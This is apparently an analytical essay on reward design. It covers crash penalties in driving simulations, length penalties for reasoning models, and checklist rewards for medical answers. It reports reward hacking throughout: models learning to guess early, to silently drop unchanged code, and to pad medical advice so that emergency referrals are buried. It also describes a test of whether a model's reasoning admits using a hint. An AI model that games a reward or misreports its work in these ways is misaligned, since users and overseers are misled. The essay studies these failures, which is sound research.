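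The audit's second test finds the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, and G the total reward for a drive. The two choices are equal when

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

which gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) ÷ (G(success) − G(crash))

For every crash there are then p ÷ (1 − p) successful trips. The crashed trip itself covers half the route, so

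km per collision = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

One of the two rewards that passed the ordering test is for crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across.

| Outcome | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses in 4 seconds | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |
| Waits out the 20-second limit | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |

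The break-even probability of a safe crossing, p, is therefore (−1 + 10.1) ÷ (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five safe crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so any policy that averages more than 0.11 km between crashes scores better than one that never enters the intersection. This threshold is low partly because waiting is penalised. Without that penalty, it would rise to 0.26 km.

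The other reward that passed comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second, and comes out at 1.02 km per collision. The car averaged only about 1.4 metres per second, close to walking pace, so the penalty for a collision was only about 2,300 points. At 10 metres per second it would be about 100,000.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported collisions. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash most often. Multiplying their rate by 37, an estimate of the added risk from a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08, gives a rough crash rate for a drunk teenager. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, the most cautious of the nine, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would score as well as a parked car.

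The comparison is harsh on the intersection reward, because crossing an intersection is more dangerous than driving most 20-metre stretches of road. But counting each crossing as a full kilometre of ordinary driving would still give only 5.6 km per collision, compared with roughly 2,000 km for the drunk teenager. To match that figure over 20-metre crossings, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. Training software that clips rewards would undo a penalty that large. Knox warns about this in a set of slides, using the example of a reward that subtracts 1,000,000 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the destination. Clipping both to between −1 and 1, much as DQN did with Atari scores, makes them equal in size.

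### Can the penalty be too large?

The usual objection to a huge crash penalty is that the car never learns to drive. It crashes constantly early in training, and if the penalty is large enough, a bad driver does best by staying put. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) reports this effect in simulated cars trained at Apple to merge and to turn across traffic. A collision earned −50, an unfinished manoeuvre earned 0, and success earned 50·e^(−steps/50) + 10. Raising the collision penalty to about 1,000, in an attempt to make the policies safer, made them overly conservative, and they often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

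The indifference formula fits the observed behavior. A turn that takes 50 steps earns about 28.4. With a crash penalty of 50, attempting the turn beats waiting if the car crashes on fewer than 36 percent of attempts. With a penalty of 1,000, the limit drops to 2.8 percent, and an agent early in training crashes far more often than that.

*DriveMind* (2025) describes the same problem in the older rewards it used for comparison. Agents given only collision penalties settled at speeds near zero, and agents given a more detailed reward with a heavy collision penalty often drove too cautiously. Excessive caution can also arise without a specific collision penalty. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that a legged robot trained from scratch tends to stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. The remedy was a bonus for keeping its forward speed close to the commanded speed.

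Knox and colleagues agree that a car can get stuck this way, but they reject lenient penalties as the solution. Whether a penalty stops the car from driving depends on its current skill, while the acceptable crash rate depends on what people will tolerate. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using a temporary penalty that starts small and rises to its true value as the driving improves. In the Apple example, a car that crashes on 20 percent of its attempts would keep driving at a penalty of 50 but stay parked at 1,000. Once it crashes on only 1 percent, it would keep driving at either penalty.

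This seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues didn't test it in their audit. They leave it to others to study whether agents can learn from rewards that pass their tests.

Tang and colleagues instead left the penalty at 50. Their network estimates the spread of possible total rewards as well as the average, and the policy maximizes the average over an adjustable share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 percent. Reducing that share made the cars wait for wider gaps and lowered the probability of a collision.

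### Driving rewards since the audit

In several later driving rewards, the penalty for a crash is still small compared with the reward for driving. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 1.5 points per unit of forward progress and subtracts 5 for a collision. If the unit is a metre, the car makes up the penalty in less than four metres. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), reaching the goal adds 1, each collision subtracts 0.75, and the car can continue after a crash. A car that reaches the goal with one collision therefore scores 0.25, which is more than the 0 it would get for staying parked. With two collisions, it scores −0.5.

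*Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets the collision penalty at 20 points but caps it at half of what the car has earned so far in the episode. Because of this cap, a car that makes progress and then crashes once still scores higher than a parked car, and a car that crashes before earning anything loses no points.

A collision penalty that grows with speed can also make a slow crash preferable to a timeout with a fixed penalty. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) subtracts 1 + v for a collision at v metres per second and 10 for taking too long to make progress. On those two terms alone, a collision below 9 metres per second (about 32 km/h) is penalised less than timing out. The reward's other terms may change this.

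However, making the penalty depend on speed fixes a fault of the fixed penalty, which is the same for a scrape as for a wreck and so gives the car no reason to brake once a collision is unavoidable. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends including the speed of impact, and notes that a penalty triggered only by contact scores a near miss the same as safe driving. *REAP* (2026), on automated parking, still describes a fixed penalty for any collision as the standard method, and adds a softer penalty for driving too close to obstacles.

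Designers have also changed what happens after a crash. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that collides stops immediately and stays in the simulation as an obstacle for the others. If step costs continue to apply, a crashed car incurs the same costs as a parked one, plus the collision penalty, so crashing doesn't let it escape them.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give each car a random collision weight C between 0 and 1. A collision subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v) points, where v is the car's speed in metres per second, and ends the drive only if C is at least 0.5. They justify ending the drive by pointing out that a real drive ends after a collision and earns nothing more. At 10 metres per second, a car with C = 0.4 loses 0.8 points, slightly more than it gets for reaching three waypoints at 0.25 points each, and drives on.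 A car with C = 0.5 loses 1 point and everything it could still have earned, so a small increase in the weight makes the deterrent much larger, particularly early in a drive.

*SceneFactory* (2026) gives 45 points for reaching the goal, subtracts 6 for a collision, and penalises speeds below 1 metre per second so that the car won't learn to stop and wait. On the goal and collision terms alone, a policy could collide seven times for every success and still have a positive total reward.

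### Tuning rewards by trial and error

The designers of the rewards in eight of the audited papers told Knox and colleagues that they had trained an agent, looked at what it did, adjusted the reward and tried again. This process does catch some errors. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that designers had noticed any such loopholes and tuned them away. But the process shows designers only what one algorithm did in the situations they tried, where a reward that ranks a crash above staying parked may cause no visible trouble.

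Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that designing rewards by trial and error is common outside driving too. Of 24 reinforcement learning experts they surveyed, 92 percent had used trial and error for their most recent reward. They then asked 30 experts to design a reward for a small grid world in which an agent must stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

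Even in a world simple enough to check by hand, 53 percent of the experts submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. This happened mainly because they rated how good each state was without considering how the ratings add up. One expert gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, −1 to being hungry and thirsty, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. Each number looks sensible alone, but an agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 on every step, so, as with the survival bonus, the best policy is to keep collecting it by drinking forever.

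Experts also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards, their ranking under one discount factor barely predicted their ranking under another.

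Language models can now run this loop, writing a reward, reading the training results and revising it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots and tests 30 ways to improve them. Only four clearly helped. Two of the researchers also watched recordings of the trained policies. On a humanoid benchmark, 9 of 67 policies earned at least three quarters of the available reward, and both raters judged all nine unnatural. The team then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the nine, so the fault lay in the benchmark's reward. The study is small, with only two raters, but some of the failures take little judgement to spot. One policy, for a robot that scratches a patient's itch, scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000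 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

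## Length limits in training reasoning models

In several of the driving rewards, a penalty for every step made an early crash score better than a slow trip. A similar problem arises with language models that reason at length. To get shorter answers, developers penalize length or cut answers off, and if designed carelessly, either method can reward a model for giving up early.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Most of its training problems have answers that software can check, and the basic reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

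### Why training lengthens answers

The basic reward is the same for a right answer in 50 tokens as for one in 2,000. Another round of checking doesn't lower the reward and sometimes corrects a wrong answer, so training often makes answers longer.

GRPO adds to this because its original form averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a long answer counts for less. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much per token as a wrong answer of 1,000. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition. Its training method gives every token equal weight instead.

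Training also rewards chat models for rambling, because the learned models that score their answers tend to give long ones higher scores. When Li, Lou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against such a scorer in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), its average answer on a chat benchmark doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

Long responses require more money, memory and time, and they aren't always better. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained the same models with length penalties of different strengths. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with a penalty scored 24.7 percent with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without one scored 19.5 percent with more than 12,000. As the model's responses grew longer, its most frequent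 final answer to a problem kept improving, but individual responses departed from that answer more often. Qwen3-1.7B, however, did as well or slightly better without a penalty.

### The reward on each side of the limit

The crudest limit is truncation. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, cut each answer at L tokens and then mark what remains:

R = 1 if the answer is right and ℓ ≤ L, otherwise 0

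Here ℓ is the answer's length in tokens. If L is 4,000, a right answer of 4,000 tokens gets a reward of 1, while a right answer of 4,001 tokens gets 0, the same as a wrong answer of any length. The scorer can't distinguish the overlong right answer from a wrong one because it doesn't receive the end of the overlong answer.

A model close to the limit therefore does best to stop and guess. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) reports that models trained this way learn to finish with ambiguous or partly complete answers, and it gives wrong answers a reward of −1 to discourage them. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) strengthens the incentive to guess by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for exceeding the limit.

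*DAPO* replaces the sudden loss with a ramp. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the reward then adds a length penalty:

- 0 up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − ℓ) ÷ 4,096 from there to 20,480 tokens
- −1 beyond that

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway along the penalty ramp and earns 0.5. One that finishes just before the end of the ramp earns about 0, roughly one point more than a short wrong answer. Generation stops at 20,480 tokens, and an answer still unfinished at that point has no result to mark, so it earns −1 for correctness and −1 for length, a total of −2. The ramp replaces the jump at 16,384 tokens with a gradual decline but leaves a two-point drop at the hard stop, which fewer answers should reach.

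A third design leaves small differences in length alone. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, add a length term S to the reward for right answers only:

- S = 0.5 if ℓ is within 200 tokens of the shortest right answer in the group
- S = 0.5 − (ℓ − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest) otherwise

The second line measures from the shortest answer, not from the edge of the free zone, so the reward drops at the edge. Suppose the right answers run from 500 to 1,500 tokens. At 700 tokens S is 0.5, and at 701 it is 0.3. If the longest right answer were 701 tokens, its S would be −0.5, so one extra token would lose a full point. Measuring from the edge would remove the jump.

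The simplest penalty on right answers alone has no free zone. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested this version:

R = c + 0.3·c·(1 − ℓ/8,192)

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns between 1.3 and 1, depending on its length, and a wrong answer earns 0.

Li and colleagues' own method, GR³ (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), divides the reward by a factor that depends on the average length in the group:

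R′ = R ÷ (1 + 0.33·ℓ/average)

A correct answer of average length earns 0.75. A correct answer half that length earns 0.86, and one twice that length earns 0.60. Incorrect answers earn 0 at any length.

The table gives the reward one token below and one token above each boundary. For the free zone, it uses correct answers of 500 to 1,500 tokens, with 1 point for correctness. It excludes any separate points for format.

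| Reward | Boundary (tokens) | Right, below | Right, above | Wrong, below | Wrong, above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 4,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DAPO, start of ramp | 16,384 | 1 | 0.9998 | −1 | −1.0002 |
| DAPO, hard stop | 20,480 | about 0 | −2 (cut off) | about −2 | −2 |
| Free zone | 700 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answers only | 8,192 | 1 | 0 (cut off) | 0 | 0 |
| GR³ | none (shown at the average) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

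### When every answer is right

When answers are truncated at a length limit, all correct answers within the limit receive the same reward. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so it learns nothing from a group in which every answer is correct and within the limit. If the reward instead changes gradually with length, GRPO learns only about length from such a group.

Under the penalty on right answers only, four right answers of 2,000, 2,200, 2,400 and 2,600 tokens earn 1.227, 1.219, 1.212 and 1.205. The highest and lowest rewards differ by about 0.02, but after GRPO's rescaling the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A smaller weight on length would not change them. Training makes the two longer answers less likely, although both are right.

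Such groups are common once a model is good at its training problems. *DLER*, another NVIDIA paper (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), reports that in the middle and later stages of one run, the model got all 16 answers right on nearly 40 percent of the problems in each batch.

GR³ can also discourage right answers for being long. If 15 of 16 answers are right and one of those is 1.5 times the average length, it earns about 0.67, which is below the group's mean of about 0.70, so training discourages it. Li and colleagues set the penalty strength at 0.33 because a right answer of average length then almost never falls below its group's mean. They also discard groups in which every answer gets the top reward. *DAPO* discards groups that are all right or all wrong.

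### Rewarding quick failure

Now suppose the designer penalizes every answer for length, right or wrong, so that R = c − 0.3·ℓ/8,192. If the same four answers are all wrong, their advantages are again +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The shortest wrong answer gets a larger advantage than the +1 a right answer gets in a group that is half right and half wrong when length plays no part. The all-wrong group trains the model to fail sooner without helping it solve the problem, and a model that reasons less will probably produce more all-wrong groups.

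Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with this reward and several others, using groups of 16 answers and 1,200 training steps. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only (1,000 steps) | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Length penalty on every answer | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for short right answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
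| Bonus for short right answers, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| ACOER | 88.4% | 2,134 |

On the 2025 AIME, the model with the penalty on every answer solved none of the 30 problems.

The paper's remedy, ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward), gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers and measures their length against a budget that tracks the recent average for correct answers. The bonus starts small, grows while accuracy holds, and shrinks when accuracy falls by more than two points. The model kept its overall accuracy on MATH-500, but its score on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent.

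Lee and colleagues' explanation of the collapse is partly wrong. When all the answers in a group are wrong and their lengths converge, the advantages stay bounded rather than growing without limit, as the paper claims they do. With two answers of different lengths, the advantages are always +1 and −1, and with 16 answers, none can exceed √15, or about 3.9. The damage occurs because the push stays the same size even when the differences in length become trivial.

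They also conclude that any continuous length penalty on wrong answers leads to collapse. By their count, all eight methods they class this way collapsed, as did one of the six others. Some of their own results don't fit this conclusion. One of the two runs with a bonus only for right answers collapsed, and so did their version of GRPO-LEAD, which fell to 55.8 percent although its formula gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. Another run, with a penalty on wrong answers 30 times weaker than the bonus, ended at 65.8 percent. But the formula printed for that run penalizes short wrong answers the most, the reverse of the paper's analysis, so it's unclear what the run shows.

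Plain truncation can have the same result. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with truncation, only on problems it solved at most half the time. Its answers became very short and its accuracy fell, even though wrong answers earned 0 regardless of length. They attribute this to the model having too few correct answers to learn from. Training on the easier problems was stable, and did about as well on the hard 2025 AIME as training on the full set.

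Other experiments support the narrower claim that penalizing wrong answers for length is risky. Yuan and colleagues tested the length reward from Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 model. This reward rescales the answer lengths in each group to a fixed range, so even small differences in length have the full effect, and it penalizes wrong answers in the longer half of that range. Moonshot introduced it only late in training, but Yuan and colleagues used it from the start. In one mathematics setting, the model's answers shrank to 9 tokens and its accuracy fell to zero. With their own reward, which also switches off the length term when accuracy drops, the model averaged 48.0 percent across five benchmarks, compared with 47.2 percent without a length term, and its final answers were 1,700 tokens instead of 3,072. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave shorter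 answers and was more accurate when the length reward applied only to right answers than when it applied to all answers.

Applying a length penalty to wrong answers doesn't always cause collapse. The penalty Nohara and colleagues used for the 24.7 percent result on the AIME applies to every answer, right or wrong, but it gets weaker on problems the model usually fails. They otherwise followed DAPO's recipe, which discards groups where every answer is wrong. This evidence doesn't isolate a single cause, but combining a length penalty on wrong answers with groups where only length varies looks especially dangerous.

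Designers still disagree about how to treat the length of wrong answers. *ERR+* (2026) penalizes wrong answers that are longer than their group's average but gives no bonus to shorter ones, although the average can itself fall as training goes on.

### Does truncation have to cost accuracy?

Hou and colleagues trained three models with truncation, using either a single limit or one lowered from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000 tokens. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

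| Model | Limit | Accuracy before and after | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,000 | 56.8% → 58.2% | 10,355 → 5,232 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,000 to 2,000 in stages | 56.8% → 57.4% | 10,355 → 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 4,000 to 2,000 in stages | 65.7% → 63.2% | 5,914 → 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 4,000 | 85.6% → 83.5% | 8,763 → 5,300 |
| QwQ-32B | 4,000 to 2,000 in stages | 85.6% → 82.4% | 8,763 → 4,494 |

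The first model was trained to imitate a larger one and had not yet had reinforcement learning. It had room to improve, which may have hidden the harm done by the limit. The other two had already had reinforcement learning, and both lost accuracy. QwQ-32B lost the most on the AIME, where its score fell from 78.8 to 72.5 percent under the staged limits. For each final model, the team picked the version with the shortest output among those that kept at least 90 percent of the original accuracy on older AIME problems, and this choice also affected the size of the losses.

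The models exceeded the length limit once training was over. The first model, trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, averaged 8,301 tokens on the AIME in tests that allowed up to 32,768. Truncation had shortened its responses, but it still used more tokens on hard problems.

Liu and colleagues blame the lost accuracy on how training uses the reward, not on truncation itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with a 4,000-token limit and 16 answers per problem, and changed three things.

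They first replaced GRPO's per-problem standard deviation with one computed over the whole batch. If 15 answers to a problem run over the limit and one fits and is right, ordinary GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 3.9, so one lucky short answer has a very large effect on the update. With a batch-wide standard deviation, the group's advantages are no longer scaled up by its own small one. With this change alone, AIME accuracy recovered after about 100 steps and ended about three points above ordinary GRPO, at a similar length.

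The second change raised GRPO's limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability. The tokens that hit this limit included words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning, and raising it kept the model exploring. The last change was to discard problems whose answers all earned 0 or all earned 1. Early in training, nearly half the problems earned 0 on every answer, mostly because all 16 answers exceeded the length limit. Without this change, the model's answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the length limit.

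With all three changes, average length over five benchmarks fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose slightly on every benchmark. The new model could write 256 answers to an AIME problem in parallel in 85 seconds, while the original needed 93 seconds to write one. Liu and colleagues then tried other length penalties with the same recipe. None gave both shorter answers and higher accuracy than the rest, and plain truncation did as well as the more elaborate formulas.

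This is good evidence that the optimizer matters, because the first comparison changed it and left the reward alone. It is weaker evidence that truncation costs nothing. Li and colleagues tested the released model again and got a different result on the 2024 AIME:

| 7-billion-parameter model | Liu and colleagues' test | Li and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.4%, 13,241 tokens | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens |
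| DLER, truncation at 4,000 | 55.6%, 3,230 tokens | 49.5%, 3,272 tokens |
| GRPO, no length term | not tested | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens |
| GR³ | not tested | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens |

The exam has only 30 problems, so a gap of three points is about one problem. But in the retest DLER also scored lower on the 2025 AIME, falling from 39.4 to 35.6 percent, while it improved on two easier benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also report a drop on the AIME, from 66.4 to 63.5 percent, when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model with a limit of 6,000 tokens. They attribute the drop to training problems that were too easy for that model, and recovered the accuracy by adding only the largest weight changes, scaled down, to the original model. This raised the average response length from 2,735 to 3,237 tokens, still far below the original model's 5,996.

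GR³ kept more of the benefit of training on hard problems but used more than twice as many tokens as DLER on the AIME. Which one is better depends on how many extra tokens a developer will accept to solve a few more problems. On the easier MATH-500, the two were close in Li and colleagues' test. GR³ scored 94.0 percent with 1,764 tokens, and DLER scored 93.2 percent with 1,650.

### Should over-long answers count at all?

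A trainer can also leave over-long answers out of the update, a practice known as masking or overlong filtering. The model then gets no push towards or away from them. *DAPO* argues for this because the reasoning in an answer may be sound when it hits the limit, so punishing it would send a confusing signal. Masking raised the AIME score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30 to 36 percent. Another change brought it to 38, and adding the ramped penalty then raised it to 41.

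In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze calls masking a mistake and writes that it "does not induce pressure. It is the absence of pressure." A user who asks a hard question will get the over-long answer, so training should teach the model to avoid it. Harder problems also tend to need longer answers, so masking removes more of the evidence from the problems where the model most needs it. DAPO also calculates the group's mean and standard deviation before it removes the over-long answers, so they still affect how strongly the remaining answers count.

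kalomaze points to Open-R1, an open project by the company Hugging Face, where rewards rose while test scores fell, but concedes that too many other things differed to prove masking was the cause. *VL Norm* (2025) offers a more direct comparison. On an arithmetic puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model, masking produced the longest answers and DAPO's ramp the shortest. Neither improved accuracy in that setting.

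Wu and colleagues let a 1.5-billion-parameter model write up to 16,000 tokens but rewarded only correct answers within 4,000. This let them distinguish over-long answers that were correct from those that were wrong.

| Answers masked | Result |
|---|---|
| All wrong answers | Answers became very short, and reasoning collapsed after about 400 steps |
| All over-long answers | After about 200 steps the model began to run over, and nearly all the over-long answers were wrong |
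| Right but over-long answers | Accuracy rose above the version without masking, and answers became longer |

The second row supports kalomaze's objection, and the third supports the concern in DAPO about punishing sound reasoning. Sparing only the correct answers would address both, but the trainer would then have to generate up to 16,000 tokens per answer to find out which ones are correct. Wu and colleagues got the best balance of length and accuracy by stopping every answer at 4,000 tokens and counting the unfinished ones as failures. They think this worked because it shortened the failures. When the model could write 16,000 tokens, its failures were much longer than its successes, so it learned to associate brevity with correctness.

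### Side effects on other tasks

A length penalty can change how a model behaves on tasks outside its training. This happened with Qwen3-4B after 100 steps of training on mathematics with a penalty on correct answers only. A correct answer of average length received a reward of 0.8, while shorter ones received more and longer ones less. The training did not divide by the group's standard deviation. The model kept its accuracy on the AIME.

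The model was asked to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one misspelled word. Before training, it checked the text word by word and answered correctly in 94 of 100 attempts. After training, it answered correctly in 84. In half of the failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. When instructed to work step by step, it went back to checking word by word.

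A more heavily penalized version of the model took shortcuts with code. When asked to move one function out of a class and return the whole program, it often omitted the functions at the end that needed no changes. When the order changed so that a later function needed editing, the model included it. The model made the necessary edits but left out unchanged code, so a user who pasted its answer into a project would have lost code.

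On 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, the penalized model refused curtly more often and explained its refusals less often. Its compliance rate changed little. Two other small models shifted in the same direction.

More surprisingly, the penalized model's written reasoning was more honest. The test gives the model a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. If the model switches to that option, its reasoning should state that the hint decided its answer. The penalized model's reasoning did so more often, although shorter reasoning might be expected to leave this out, and the rate rose as the model's answers to mathematics problems became shorter. The same thing happened with the two other models.

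Part of the increase might come from the change in length, since models admit to using the hint more often in answers of some lengths than others. But about 59 percent of the increase remained after controlling for length. The result also depends on what counts as an admission. Honesty fell after a length penalty in an earlier test that counted any mention of the hint, whereas this test required the reasoning to rely on the hint openly. A model that mentions the professor and then claims to have decided independently would pass the earlier test but fail this one.

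## Checklist rewards for medical advice

Software can't mark advice to a parent whose baby has a fever the way it marks the answer to a mathematics problem. For open questions like the parent's, developers often use a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria specific to the question. A second language model, the judge, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. Training needs one number per answer, so a formula combines the judge's verdicts.

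### How a checklist becomes a reward

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list more than a dozen ways of combining verdicts. The usual one is a weighted sum, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls explicit aggregation. The judge gives each criterion a verdict s, which is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Each criterion also has a weight w, which is negative for faults the answer should avoid. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training on medical questions, the formula is

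R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (sum of the positive weights), clipped to the range 0 to 1

Suppose three desirable items have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and one fault has a weight of −4. An answer with the first two items and the fault earns (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.4. Dividing by the sum of the positive weights puts long and short rubrics on the same scale.

The upper clip never takes effect, because a perfect answer scores exactly 1. The lower clip raises negative scores to 0. An answer with only the 2-point item and the fault would otherwise score −0.2, so a second fault would not reduce its reward. The lower clip matters little in the medical rubrics discussed here, because their weights are nearly all positive.

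Each criterion therefore works as a small threshold bonus. The study gives an example in which a user asks what could be causing neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, including these four:

| Criterion | Weight | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lists urgent warning signs | 10 | 4.3% |
| Avoids giving a single certain diagnosis | 9 | 3.9% |
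| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | 3.4% |
| Describes whiplash or muscle strain as common | 7 | 3.0% |

Repeating what the user has just said earns 80 percent as much as listing the warning signs. An answer that omits the warning signs loses 10 points, but it can earn 15 by repeating that there was an accident and mentioning whiplash. The weights don't depend on how hard each criterion is to meet, so a policy gets the most reward for its effort from the easy ones.

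Some methods replace the yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability that the answer meets the criterion, which should turn each jump in reward into a gradual change. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), confident judgments have probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that they are nearly the same as yes-or-no verdicts.

### Higher coverage, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO and the weighted sum. The medical questions and rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection. Each model wrote eight answers to each question, and a judge, Doubao-mini, scored them. The study repeated each training run three times.

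It then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, and describes its scoring as compensatory, meaning that credit on one criterion can make up for a failure on another. The study used two scores:

- Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own rubric for each conversation, the number that published work usually reports.
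- Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria that training never used. They check whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both. In a separate check, its verdicts matched physicians' almost as well as the physicians' matched one another's (balanced F1 of 0.62 versus 0.65).

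| Model | Coverage before and after | Appropriateness before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 → 32.1 | 54.1 → 26.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.4 → 36.4 | 62.5 → 29.5 |

Most of the drop in appropriateness came early in training. In repeat runs of the smaller model with more checkpoints saved, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. The smaller model's average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700.

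One test prompt was, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. Under the first, an emergency referral must not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. Under the second, the model must either find out what it needs to judge the urgency or give advice for each likely situation. In another case, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

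Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained 4B model on medical questions. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 66 percent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94 percent. But on writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model.

### What the reward pays for

The incentive was visible before training. The study took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions, edited them in ways that resemble what trained models do, and scored them again. The table shows the change in reward on a scale of 0 to 100. In the last column, the same criteria are grouped, and a group counts toward the reward only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

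| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Paraphrasing an answer should not change its score, so differences of about a point are probably noise. Deleting the most important advice did not lower the weighted sum by more than this noise, while naming one more item raised it by about seven points. If the two effects simply add, doing both would raise the score by more than six points.

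Adding correct, relevant but unrequested material raised the score even more, by 22.7 points. Training on this reward therefore encourages long answers even when everything in them is true.

The same test helps explain why the harm was greatest in medicine. Under the weighted sum, naming an item in a medical answer earned 32 percent as much reward as adding real content, compared with 13 percent in dialogue and 7 percent in writing. In science it earned nothing, because mentioning a derivation doesn't satisfy a rubric that requires one. Science answers still became less appropriate, because real but unnecessary content earned reward there too.

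### Paying for groups instead of items

The study's remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups before training. The groups follow the phases of a medical decision, such as ruling out an emergency or planning tests. Let q be 1 if the answer complies with a criterion, either by including something desirable or by avoiding a fault, and 0 if it doesn't. Group k has a weight Wₖ, the sum of its criteria's weights with any minus signs removed, and the reward is

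R = Σ Wₖ × (product of the q values in group k) ÷ Σ Wₖ

One failure makes the product 0, so a group pays its full weight or nothing.

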